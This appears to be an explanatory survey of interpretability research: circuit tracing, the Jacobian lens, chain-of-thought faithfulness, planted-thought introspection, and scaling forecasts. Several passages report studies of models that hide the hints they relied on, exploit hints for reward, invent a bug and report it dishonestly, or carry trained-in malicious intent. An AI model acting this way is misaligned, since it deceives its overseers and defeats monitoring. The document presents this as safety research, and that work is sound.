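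The interventions mostly agreed with the diagram. When the researchers reversed the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path collapsed, while the paths for size stayed largely intact. Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still correct, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 plus 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for "ends in 9" should give 92, since 6 plus 6 is 12, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn readers not to take this kind of numerology too seriously. The diagram correctly predicted which part of the answer would be wrong, but it did not reliably predict what the wrong answer would be.

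Lindsey and colleagues used the same approach to test whether Haiku plans ahead when it writes verse. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line, rather than only when it reached the rhyme. Suppressing these features and boosting one for "green" changed the probability of the final word, but only when the researchers did this at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Haiku may not have been planning, or the replacement model may have lacked a feature for the word.

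### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. This was a rough impression, since satisfaction is hard to measure. They said the published examples were the successes. Even in those examples, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

The method's most important omission is attention. It copies the original model's attention patterns, so a graph can show what information moved from one token to another but not why. In one example, the 18-layer model had to complete the initials of an invented National Digital Analytics Group after the prompt supplied the N. The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mattered mainly by directing attention to the other words, which the graph could not show. The method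 also adds the copy's errors back to correct it, and the resulting error nodes are another gap because they take part in the calculation but have no meaning that a person can read.

The interventions are also a weaker check than they seem. The researchers hold part of the network fixed while they change a feature, so some of the predicted effects are bound to appear. They regard changes in the model's actual output as the best evidence, because those don't depend on the copy.

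Each graph covers one prompt. In principle, researchers could get an account that holds for every prompt by reading the fixed connections between features. When Ameisen and colleagues tried this, many of the strongest connections joined features with no obvious relation to each other. Millions of features share the same running vector, so almost all of them are connected, including pairs that are never active together. The team filtered the connections by how often both features were active at once. This made the connections easier to interpret, but it changed their ranking so much that it did more than remove noise.

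Circuit tracing is therefore much better at explaining an answer after the fact than at predicting behaviour on new prompts. It has produced some of the field's most convincing deliberate changes to a model's output, such as changing an answer from Austin to Sacramento. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. A graph of one prompt can't rule out other mechanisms on other prompts.

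The method doesn't depend on transcoders, which are expensive to train. Ameisen and colleagues noted that the same steps could work with ordinary neurons.

### The words a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic presented a less resource-intensive way to read a model's intermediate steps. They started from a technique that Merullo and colleagues had used on GPT-2, which applies the model's last operation early to see which words rank highest. The technique assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer, which is reasonable near the end of the network but less so towards the beginning.

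Gurnee and colleagues corrected for this by measuring how a small change in the running vector at a given layer alters the vector at the final layer, both for the current token and for later ones. Mathematicians call a table of such effects a Jacobian, and the team calls its method the Jacobian lens:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

Here h_ℓ(t) is the vector for token t at layer ℓ, t′ is the same token or a later one, norm rescales the vector, and W is the table that turns a final vector into scores for every word in the vocabulary. On a single prompt, the effect of a change depends on how the model is using a concept. Averaging over 1,000 prompts highlights the words that a vector makes the model more likely to say in general, now or later. The output is a ranked list of words for any layer and token, which takes little more than one multiplication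 per layer to produce.

The team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8. "Spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. The researchers then measured how much of the vector lay along the direction for "spider" and how much along the direction for "ant", exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest of the vector alone. In symbols,

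h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where V holds the two directions, c the two amounts, and σ swaps them. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

The swap might have worked only because the direction for "spider" contains a little of the direction for "8", which would have inserted the new answer directly. To test this, the team also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has worked out the number of legs. In a separate example with Claude Opus 4.5, the lens showed the steps of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in the right order, with 21 reaching the top first, then 42, then 49.

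On 50 questions like the spider one, the swap produced the intended answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In a wider test, the researchers checked whether the same swap would work for different questions. Exchanging France for China, for example, should make the model give China's capital, language and continent. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for small numbers. Failures were concentrated in cases where the lens had shown the original concept only weakly before the swap, so researchers have some warning of when the method is likely to fail.

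About 25 of the words in the lens are meaningfully active at a time, and together they explain no more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. But they matter a great deal for certain tasks. For another 90 two-step questions, the researchers used a different method to find the direction of the unspoken concept, then split it into a small part made of lens words and a much larger remainder. Swapping the small part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented it from affecting the lens words.

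Removing the ten most active lens words at each token had equally uneven effects. The strongest form of this removal left the model's scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgments almost unchanged, but reduced its accuracy on two-step questions to near zero. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these words to a global workspace, a term from a theory of how the human brain makes a small selection of information available for speech and deliberate thought. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, describe several rounds of questions to the Anthropic team in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). The team changed its report partly in response. This scrutiny is useful, but only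 Anthropic has the weights of the models used in the main experiments. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which shows that the lens can run elsewhere, but the larger claims still need to be checked.

The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 in what to say if someone interrupted it during a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. They then tested it on 27 tasks in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one, asking for a progress report without interrupting it to reflect. Training lowered an automated grader's dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.25 to 0.07. After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared in the lens while the model read the prompt. When the researchers removed 176 directions linked to such words, the score rose to 0.22. On a second test, of deceptive role-play, the same procedure reversed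 only part of the improvement, so the training must also have had effects that the procedure didn't remove.

### What the lens does not show

The lens shows concepts only as single tokens, so "prompt injection", a trick that hides instructions to a model in outside text, shows up as two separate words that a reader has to put together. A more diffuse idea may not show up at all. The lens also gives a list without grammar, so if it shows "spider", "legs" and "eight", a reader can't tell from the list how the model relates them.

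Some of the lens's lists make no sense to anyone, and most of those from the first third of the network are noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers contain something that could be put into words but the lens can't detect it, or whether they contain nothing of that kind. They also don't know what causes a concept to enter the workspace, or how to tell in advance which tasks will use the workspace.

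These gaps matter most to anyone who wants to use the lens as a safety check. The lens can reveal things that do not appear in the output. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick" at the start of replies that looked ordinary. But Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the lens would be enough, partly because a harmful behavior that training has reinforced often enough might bypass the workspace.

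Their own experiments include harmless examples of this. In one, the researchers swapped Spanish for French in the lens while Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. In another, the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, which requires keeping track of how many characters each line contains. It broke its lines in about the right place, so the information was in the model, but the lens showed no numbers anywhere in the prompt. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the number appeared in the lens, and changing it there changed the answer.

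## Can a model explain its own answers?

Circuit tracing and the Jacobian lens require access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for GPT-4. But anyone can ask GPT-4 why it gave an answer and get a reply within seconds, in ordinary English that nobody has to label.

Many researchers treat a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before its answer, as evidence of what happens inside the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked at 1,000 recent papers that use chain of thought and estimated that about a quarter present it as a way of interpreting the model. Among the papers on medicine, 16 out of 42 did.

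A model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, by predicting one token at a time. Pretraining favours explanations that resemble what people write, and RLHF favours those people rank highly. Neither process tests whether an explanation matches the computation that produced the answer.

Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found that it uses parallel calculations. When they asked it how it had got 95, its answer described carrying the 1, as children do at school. That explanation is plausible, because the school method is correct, but it isn't faithful to what the model did. A prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives a model two rules for a faithful explanation: include nothing that wasn't part of the reasoning, and leave out nothing that mattered to the answer.

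### Explanations that left out the reason

Researchers can check the second rule without looking inside the model by planting an influence on the answer and seeing whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. Before each multiple-choice question, they gave the model several solved examples, with the options reordered so that the right answer was always "(A)". The models then often chose (A) even when it was wrong. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers, and none of the explanations mentioned the order of the options.

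Researchers at Anthropic used similar prompts in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), testing a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. When the model answered directly, without solved examples, the biased prompts lowered its accuracy by 34.1 percentage points. The drop was 11.3 points when it saw examples and reasoned step by step, and 10.5 points when it saw examples and answered without reasoning. The examples seem to have made the model less susceptible to the bias, with no further benefit from the written reasoning.

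Radhakrishnan and colleagues had more success when they split each question into smaller ones and asked the model each one in a separate conversation, without the biasing material. The loss fell to 3.6 points, but accuracy on ordinary questions was lower, at 81.8% compared with 86.0% for step-by-step reasoning.

### What happens when someone edits the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They took reasoning written by an Anthropic model with 175 billion weights, cut it short or inserted mistakes, and asked the model for its answer again.

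In one question, 30% of an invented population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to work out what share of the population have at least four, and it correctly reached 7.2%. The researchers then used another model to insert a mistake into this reasoning, changing 24% to 20%. Continuing from there, the first model got 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. In this case the answer clearly depended on the reasoning.

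On other tasks it hardly did. The last column of the table shows how often the model gave a different answer when the researchers cut its reasoning short than when it reasoned in full, averaged over the cutoff points.

| Task in Lanham and colleagues' test | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Different answer when cut short |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% |
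| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% |
| MMLU (57 school and professional subjects) | 68% | 71% | 12% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 7% |
| ARC Easy (grade-school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% |

The model ignored its reasoning most on tasks it could already do without any. Of the study's eight tasks, only a test of common misconceptions broke this pattern. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a forum essay, argues that such results reveal little about honesty. If someone took control of your voice, made you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and then let you finish a sentence about the main language of Paris, you might say "French". That would contradict your stated reasoning, and the experiment would count you as unfaithful. A model that can already answer an easy question is in the same position when researchers give it corrupted reasoning.

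The same objection applies to a more worrying result, that larger models were less faithful on most tasks, because more questions are easy for larger models. Lanham and colleagues suggested this explanation themselves. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* re-examined the finding, and its title expresses the same suspicion.

Two further tests suggest that the model does use the content of its written reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots removed the gain in accuracy, so the benefit doesn't come just from extra time to compute. Rewording it left performance about the same, so the model wasn't relying on a code hidden in the choice of words.

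A model may also do work that its written reasoning doesn't show. In one example from Barez and colleagues, a model miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in the next step without mentioning the mistake. Following the written steps would give the wrong answer, so the model must have found 13 some other way.

### Predicting GPT-4 from what it says about itself

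If an explanation gives the real reason for an answer, it should help people predict the model's answers to related questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, built a test on this idea. (They are a different team from the one that compared GPT-4's March and June versions.) If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The score is

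precision = correct predictions / questions for which the explanation implies an answer

When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, GPT-4 said yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it said no when asked. The explanation was sensible and factually sound, but it gave readers the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would answer the second question.

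In one test, people read GPT-4's explanations of its answers to yes-or-no questions that combine several facts, then predicted its other answers. They were right 81.1% of the time when GPT-4 had explained before answering and 83.9% when it explained afterwards, compared with 50% for random guessing. The explanations did carry information, since the share of correct predictions fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when models had to justify the answer they had not chosen. On a second task, choosing the better of two replies to a user, predictions based on GPT-4's explanations were right more than 90% of the time, but GPT-4 made those predictions in place of human readers.

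People's ratings of how plausible an explanation was had almost no correlation with its precision (0.012). Disagreement among raters can't account for a figure that low, because two people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models on human approval may not make their explanations more precise.

Precision can be low even when a model doesn't contradict its explanation. Suppose a model's explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, but the model has wrongly learned that pigs aren't omnivores. It will then answer that pigs can't use chopsticks. High precision doesn't prove that the explanation helped, because people might have guessed the answers without it. To account for this, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) collects people's predictions before and after they see the explanation.

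### Reasoning models and the hints they use

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. In 2025 Anthropic tested two of them on questions that included hints, such as a professor's opinion or a tag in the question's data that gave an answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When further training led a model to exploit hints more often to earn rewards, it still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

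Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Young then used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. A second method searched for keywords and used a panel of three other models to judge unclear cases. Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer, using a cruder keyword count. The table shows five of the 12 models.

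| Model tested by Young | Acknowledged the hint (Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged the hint (keywords and panel) | Keywords in reasoning | Keywords in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

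Young's score for DeepSeek-R1 is almost twice Anthropic's. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge accepted more statements as acknowledgements. Qwen3.5-27B is either one of the less open models in the study or the most open, depending on the judge. A percentage for how often a model discloses its reasons therefore means little without the details of the test.

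Models disclosed a hint in 79.4% of cases when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but in only 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer. Model size made little difference. The gap between the last two columns matters most to ordinary users, who may read only the final answer. Young interprets it as models suppressing what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that a final answer is usually a summary, which leaves out most of what came before it.

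Researchers also dispute whether a model that doesn't mention a hint is being unfaithful. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes several ways a hint could work. For example, the hint might produce an argument so illogical that the model would otherwise have rejected it, or add a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. To tell these apart, researchers can restart the model many times from different points in its reasoning and see where the answers begin to shift. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and warns that a model can also mention a hint that had no influence.

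Suppose a professor's opinion leads a model to look at option (C) first and to think of more arguments for it. The model may then choose (C) because of those arguments, so an explanation that lists only them would contain nothing false. But it would break the rule against leaving things out, and someone checking whether the model defers to authority would miss the professor's influence.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

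Anthropic's hints, such as "the answer is (A)", were easy for a model to use without working anything out in writing. A harder task may require written reasoning, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and can perform only a limited number of consecutive steps before it produces a token. To perform more, it has to write down an intermediate result and build on it.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested what difference this makes in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It first repeated Anthropic's test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got the same result. It then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty for mathematics problems that the models couldn't solve unaided. One clue gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056, but a model can hardly work that out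 without writing down the counting and addition.

METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without a chain of thought. It found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. That result is far more reassuring than Anthropic's 25%, but METR used a looser standard. A model passed if it wrote out every major step, even if it claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream. When METR counted models as faithful only if they admitted using the clue, they were not reliably faithful even with these complex clues.

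A model's written steps may be enough for someone monitoring it to tell whether it used a clue. METR gave OpenAI's o3 model the problem and the chain of thought, without the clue, and asked whether the model that wrote the chain had really solved the problem. o3 correctly flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on the easy clues that models often failed to mention, presumably because a right answer with no working to support it looks suspicious.

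METR used an unusual prompt that pushed models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. METR acknowledges that this prompt may also have made models mention the clues more often. In addition, a stronger model may handle in a single pass what a weaker one had to write out, so its reasoning no longer has to show the steps. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor.

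The presence of a statement in a chain of thought is therefore better evidence than its absence. If a model writes that it is copying an answer from the grading code, a developer has good reason to investigate. If the model doesn't mention copying, that is some evidence that it didn't copy when copying would have required written reasoning, but very little when copying was easy.

### Can a model notice a planted thought?

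A model might also be able to report on its internal state directly, much as a person can say what they are thinking about. To check such a report, researchers need to know what the state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic met this requirement by creating the state himself.

To plant the idea of poetry, for instance, Lindsey recorded the model's activations on the request "Tell me about poetry" and subtracted its average activations on the same request with other words in place of "poetry". The difference is a vector that represents poetry. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, added the vector to the model's activations about two-thirds of the way through the layers, and asked whether it noticed anything. A response counted as a success only if it answered yes, named the right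 concept, and reported noticing something before using the word "poetry".

At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. With nothing injected, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials, though the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 3%. Since a model is very unlikely to guess a randomly chosen word, its report must have drawn on some information about the injected concept.

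To check whether the injection simply made the model more inclined to say yes, Lindsey asked unrelated questions to which the right answer was no. The injection didn't produce more yeses. Another version of the experiment tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought only because this let it mention the word it was being pushed towards. In that version, the model could name any concept if it detected nothing, so it could mention the word without claiming to detect a thought. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

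A third possibility is that the model detects a disturbance but cannot tell what it is about. Opus 4.1 also reported an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials with random vectors, which stand for no particular concept, though only at a much higher strength. For this reason, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) scores noticing a thought separately from naming it, and gives no credit when a model names the right word after denying that it noticed anything. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) takes the sceptical side in its title. If models detect only that something is unusual, their reports could serve as a warning but would not explain an answer.

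Even Lindsey's positive results are fragile. After Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", one reply denied any injected thought but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without describing the experiment, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept. Models with only pretraining did no better than chance, because they claimed to detect thoughts about as often when none had been injected. Lindsey also cautions that the successful replies contain details nobody can verify, such as what the thought supposedly felt like.

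Another experiment comes closer to asking a model to explain an answer. Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced its reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into its activations before the forced reply, Opus 4.1 more often said it had meant the word. It then gave a reason why the sentence had made it think of bread, although Lindsey had chosen the word at random. Injecting the concept after the reply did not have this effect, so the model seems to use its earlier state to judge what it intended.

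## Why could developers predict a model's loss but not its abilities?

Developers can train a small model many times and adjust its settings after each attempt, but OpenAI considered that infeasible for a run as large as GPT-4's. It therefore tried to forecast the result before GPT-4 finished training, using smaller models that needed a tiny fraction of the compute.

### A curve from small models to GPT-4

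The first thing OpenAI forecast was GPT-4's loss. For a single token,

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

and a model's loss is the average over a large collection of text. With natural logarithms, a model that gives the right token a probability of 17% has a loss of about 1.8 on it, and one that gives it 30% has a loss of about 1.2. A model that was certain and right would have a loss of zero.

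OpenAI assumed that the loss depends on the computation used in training, C, according to the formula

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where a, b and c are numbers chosen to fit the small models. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much computation a developer used. Some loss always remains because text is never fully predictable, and nobody can be sure which word follows "My favourite city is".

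Suppose a developer has trained three small models and wants to forecast the loss of a much larger one.

| Computation, as a share of the full run | Loss (invented) |
|---|---|
| 1/100,000,000 | 4.2 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 2.6 |
| 1/10,000 | 1.8 |
| 1 (forecast) | 1.2 |

The first hundredfold increase in computation lowers the loss by 1.6, and the second lowers it by 0.8, half as much. Reaching the full run takes two more hundredfold increases. If the pattern holds, they lower the loss by 0.4 and then 0.2, to 1.2. Each further hundredfold increase would lower the loss by half as much as the one before, so the loss would never fall below 1.0. In the formula, c is 1.0, a is 0.2 and b is about −0.15.

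OpenAI fitted its curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without any partial results. It measured the loss on its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss landed very close to the curve. According to Bowman, the small models together used about 0.1% of the resources that GPT-4 did.

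This forecast was impressive, but it didn't cover what GPT-4 would be able to do. The loss is an average over every kind of text, and one ability may affect very little of that text. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to an addition problem, and a larger model learns to add, so its loss on those tokens falls from 2.0 to 0.1. Its average loss would fall by about 0.000002. A developer could therefore forecast the loss correctly to four decimal places without knowing that the next model would be able to add.

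### Forecasting working programs

OpenAI also tried to forecast something closer to an ability. HumanEval is a set of programming problems that ask a model to write short functions in the language Python. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that, averaged over a set of problems, the pass rates approximately followed

−average of log(pass rate) = αC⁻ᵏ

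where α and k are positive numbers fitted to smaller models. The logarithm is useful because it separates different degrees of failure. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and one that succeeds once in 100 would both look hopeless on an ordinary test, but the second is much further along.

Suppose the typical pass rate is 1.8% for a model trained with 1/100,000 of the full run's computation and 13.5% for one trained with 1/1,000. The left side of the formula is then 4 for the first model and 2 for the second, so a hundredfold increase in computation halves the value. The full run uses a thousand times as much computation as the second model, which lowers the value to about 0.7, equivalent to a typical pass rate of 49%.

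OpenAI registered its forecasts before GPT-4's training ended, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one whose results OpenAI charted. It was almost as accurate for the other groups except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than expected.

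OpenAI doesn't explain the miss. One possible reason is that this formula has no counterpart to c, so it implies that success approaches 100% as computation grows. The forecast for easy problems would already be close to 100%, but even a strong model may keep making occasional mistakes.

The missing 15 problems matter more, because a new ability would be most surprising on problems that every small model fails. The formula uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is minus infinity if a model never solves a problem. OpenAI therefore applied it only to problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, given many attempts. As a result, its forecasts covered only abilities that small models already had in a weak form.

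Even a steady trend across small models can give the wrong forecast for a larger one. On some tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find such tasks, produced Hindsight Neglect, the betting task on which GPT-4 reversed the trend. In a made-up example of the task, a man takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5, and he happens to win. The model must decide whether he was right to take the bet. The correct answer is no, but a model that goes by the outcome answers yes. Extending the trend from OpenAI's earlier models would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worst. Instead, it got nearly every question right, even though its loss had fallen exactly as forecast.

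### Abilities that small models lack

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), published the year before GPT-4's release, collected dozens of cases in which the performance of small models did not predict what larger ones could do. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of score against model size, scores stay near chance over a wide range of sizes, then rise well above it.

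| Task in Wei and colleagues' collection | Model family | Computation of the first model clearly above chance | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| The same arithmetic test | LaMDA (Google) | 10²³ | 68 billion |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| Word in Context (word meanings) | PaLM (Google) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

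LaMDA needed over four times as much computation as GPT-3 to pass the arithmetic test, so the threshold doesn't depend only on the task. Wei and colleagues point out that better training data, for example, can enable a smaller model to gain the same ability.

GPT-3's failure on the Word in Context test misled its developers, who took a limit of the model's size for a possible limit of the method. Even at its largest size, GPT-3 did no better than chance on the test. Its developers suspected the design of the network or its training objective, and suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM had the same general design as GPT-3 and did not read in both directions, but it beat chance once Google had made it large enough.

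Techniques for improving a model's performance can also fail below a certain scale. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only models trained with about 10²³ calculations or more. Fine-tuning on instructions made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, although other researchers soon got it to work on smaller models of a different kind. A developer who tried either technique on a small model first might well have abandoned it.

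These graphs usually contain only a handful of models, which can differ greatly in size. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports a jump in arithmetic between GPT-3's two largest versions, but the largest has 13 times as many weights as the next. Those two points don't show whether the ability would have appeared suddenly or gradually in models of intermediate size.

### When ten tokens must all be right

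A year later, three Stanford researchers argued that many of the jumps came from the way people scored the models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo started from the observation that some tests give credit only for a perfect answer. If an answer is L tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, then

task success ≈ pᴸ

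The formula treats the tokens as independent of one another. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that this isn't true, but the resulting curves resemble the published ones. For an answer of ten tokens, it gives these values:

| Accuracy on each token | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.006 | 4 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
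| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The model improves steadily from one row to the next, but the success rate in the middle column barely changes as accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.70, then climbs from 11% to 90% as accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.99.

A short test exaggerates the effect. A model with a success rate of 0.6% would get every question wrong on a 100-question test more than half the time, and a researcher might conclude that it lacks the ability. On a test of 10,000 questions, it would get about 60 right.

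Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Counting only perfect answers reproduced the jump. When the researchers scored the same answers by how many tokens needed changing, the models improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance at giving perfect answers.

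They then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks for language models that had supplied many of the claimed examples. More than 92% of the emergent abilities listed there appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives full credit if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and none otherwise. On a two-option question, the second rule changes the score from 0 to 1 when the probability of the right answer rises from 0.49 to 0.51. The Brier score, here the squared gap between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. When the researchers switched to the Brier score, LaMDA's jumps on these tasks disappeared.

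Researchers also created apparent jumps in ability on purpose. They took image-processing networks that improved smoothly with size and scored them with stricter rules, such as requiring a network to classify every image in a set correctly. Under these rules, the networks seemed to acquire the ability abruptly as they grew.

Some of the claimed jumps in ability may also be due to chance. BIG-Bench has about 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 families of models, which allow tens of thousands of combinations, and a few would probably show a jump by accident.

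Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in the paper that some reported emergent abilities seemed to be products of the analysis, but they did not claim that language models cannot have such abilities. Some of the publicity was less careful. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Schaeffer said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

### What the scoring argument leaves open

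A sudden rise in test scores is no longer good evidence, by itself, of a sudden change inside a model. But most people care whether a model succeeds at the task. A bank that gets nine digits of a payment right and one wrong has still sent the wrong amount. Jason Wei argued in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that for something like arithmetic, the right answer is all that matters. Colin Raffel, who worked with Wei on the 2022 collection, said in Communications of the ACM's *What Would the Chatbot Say?* that in some cases models suddenly become able to do a task "under the natural definition of performing the task".

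Partial credit can also reward the wrong thing. The sum of 100 and 278 is 378. A rule that counts wrong digits scores 379 and 978 equally, although the first is off by 1 and the second by 600. A smooth curve under such a rule shows that the model is getting more digits right, but not necessarily that it is learning to add.

Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which scoring rules will show a sudden improvement, or when, so "these abilities are still unpredictable". The formula pᴸ partly addresses this objection, because a developer who knew how p was increasing on a particular task could work out when the success rate would rise sharply. OpenAI's forecast for HumanEval similarly measured small rates of success instead of treating them all as failure. But the developer would first have to know which task to measure,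 and small models would have to succeed at it occasionally.

Wei and colleagues had raised the scoring question themselves in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that as small models got larger, they assigned more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. They concluded that scores can hide progress, but that this did not explain why the scores eventually rose or show at what size they would.

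Other evidence suggests that some jumps remain when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested copies of models saved during training on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability given to the correct answer, and the Brier score all began to improve noticeably only after the model's loss fell below a certain level. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, also told Quanta Magazine that jumps sometimes remain under continuous measures and in tasks with a single step. If abilities do depend on thresholds in loss, a good forecast of loss becomes much more useful, but researchers can locate a threshold only by training a model past it.

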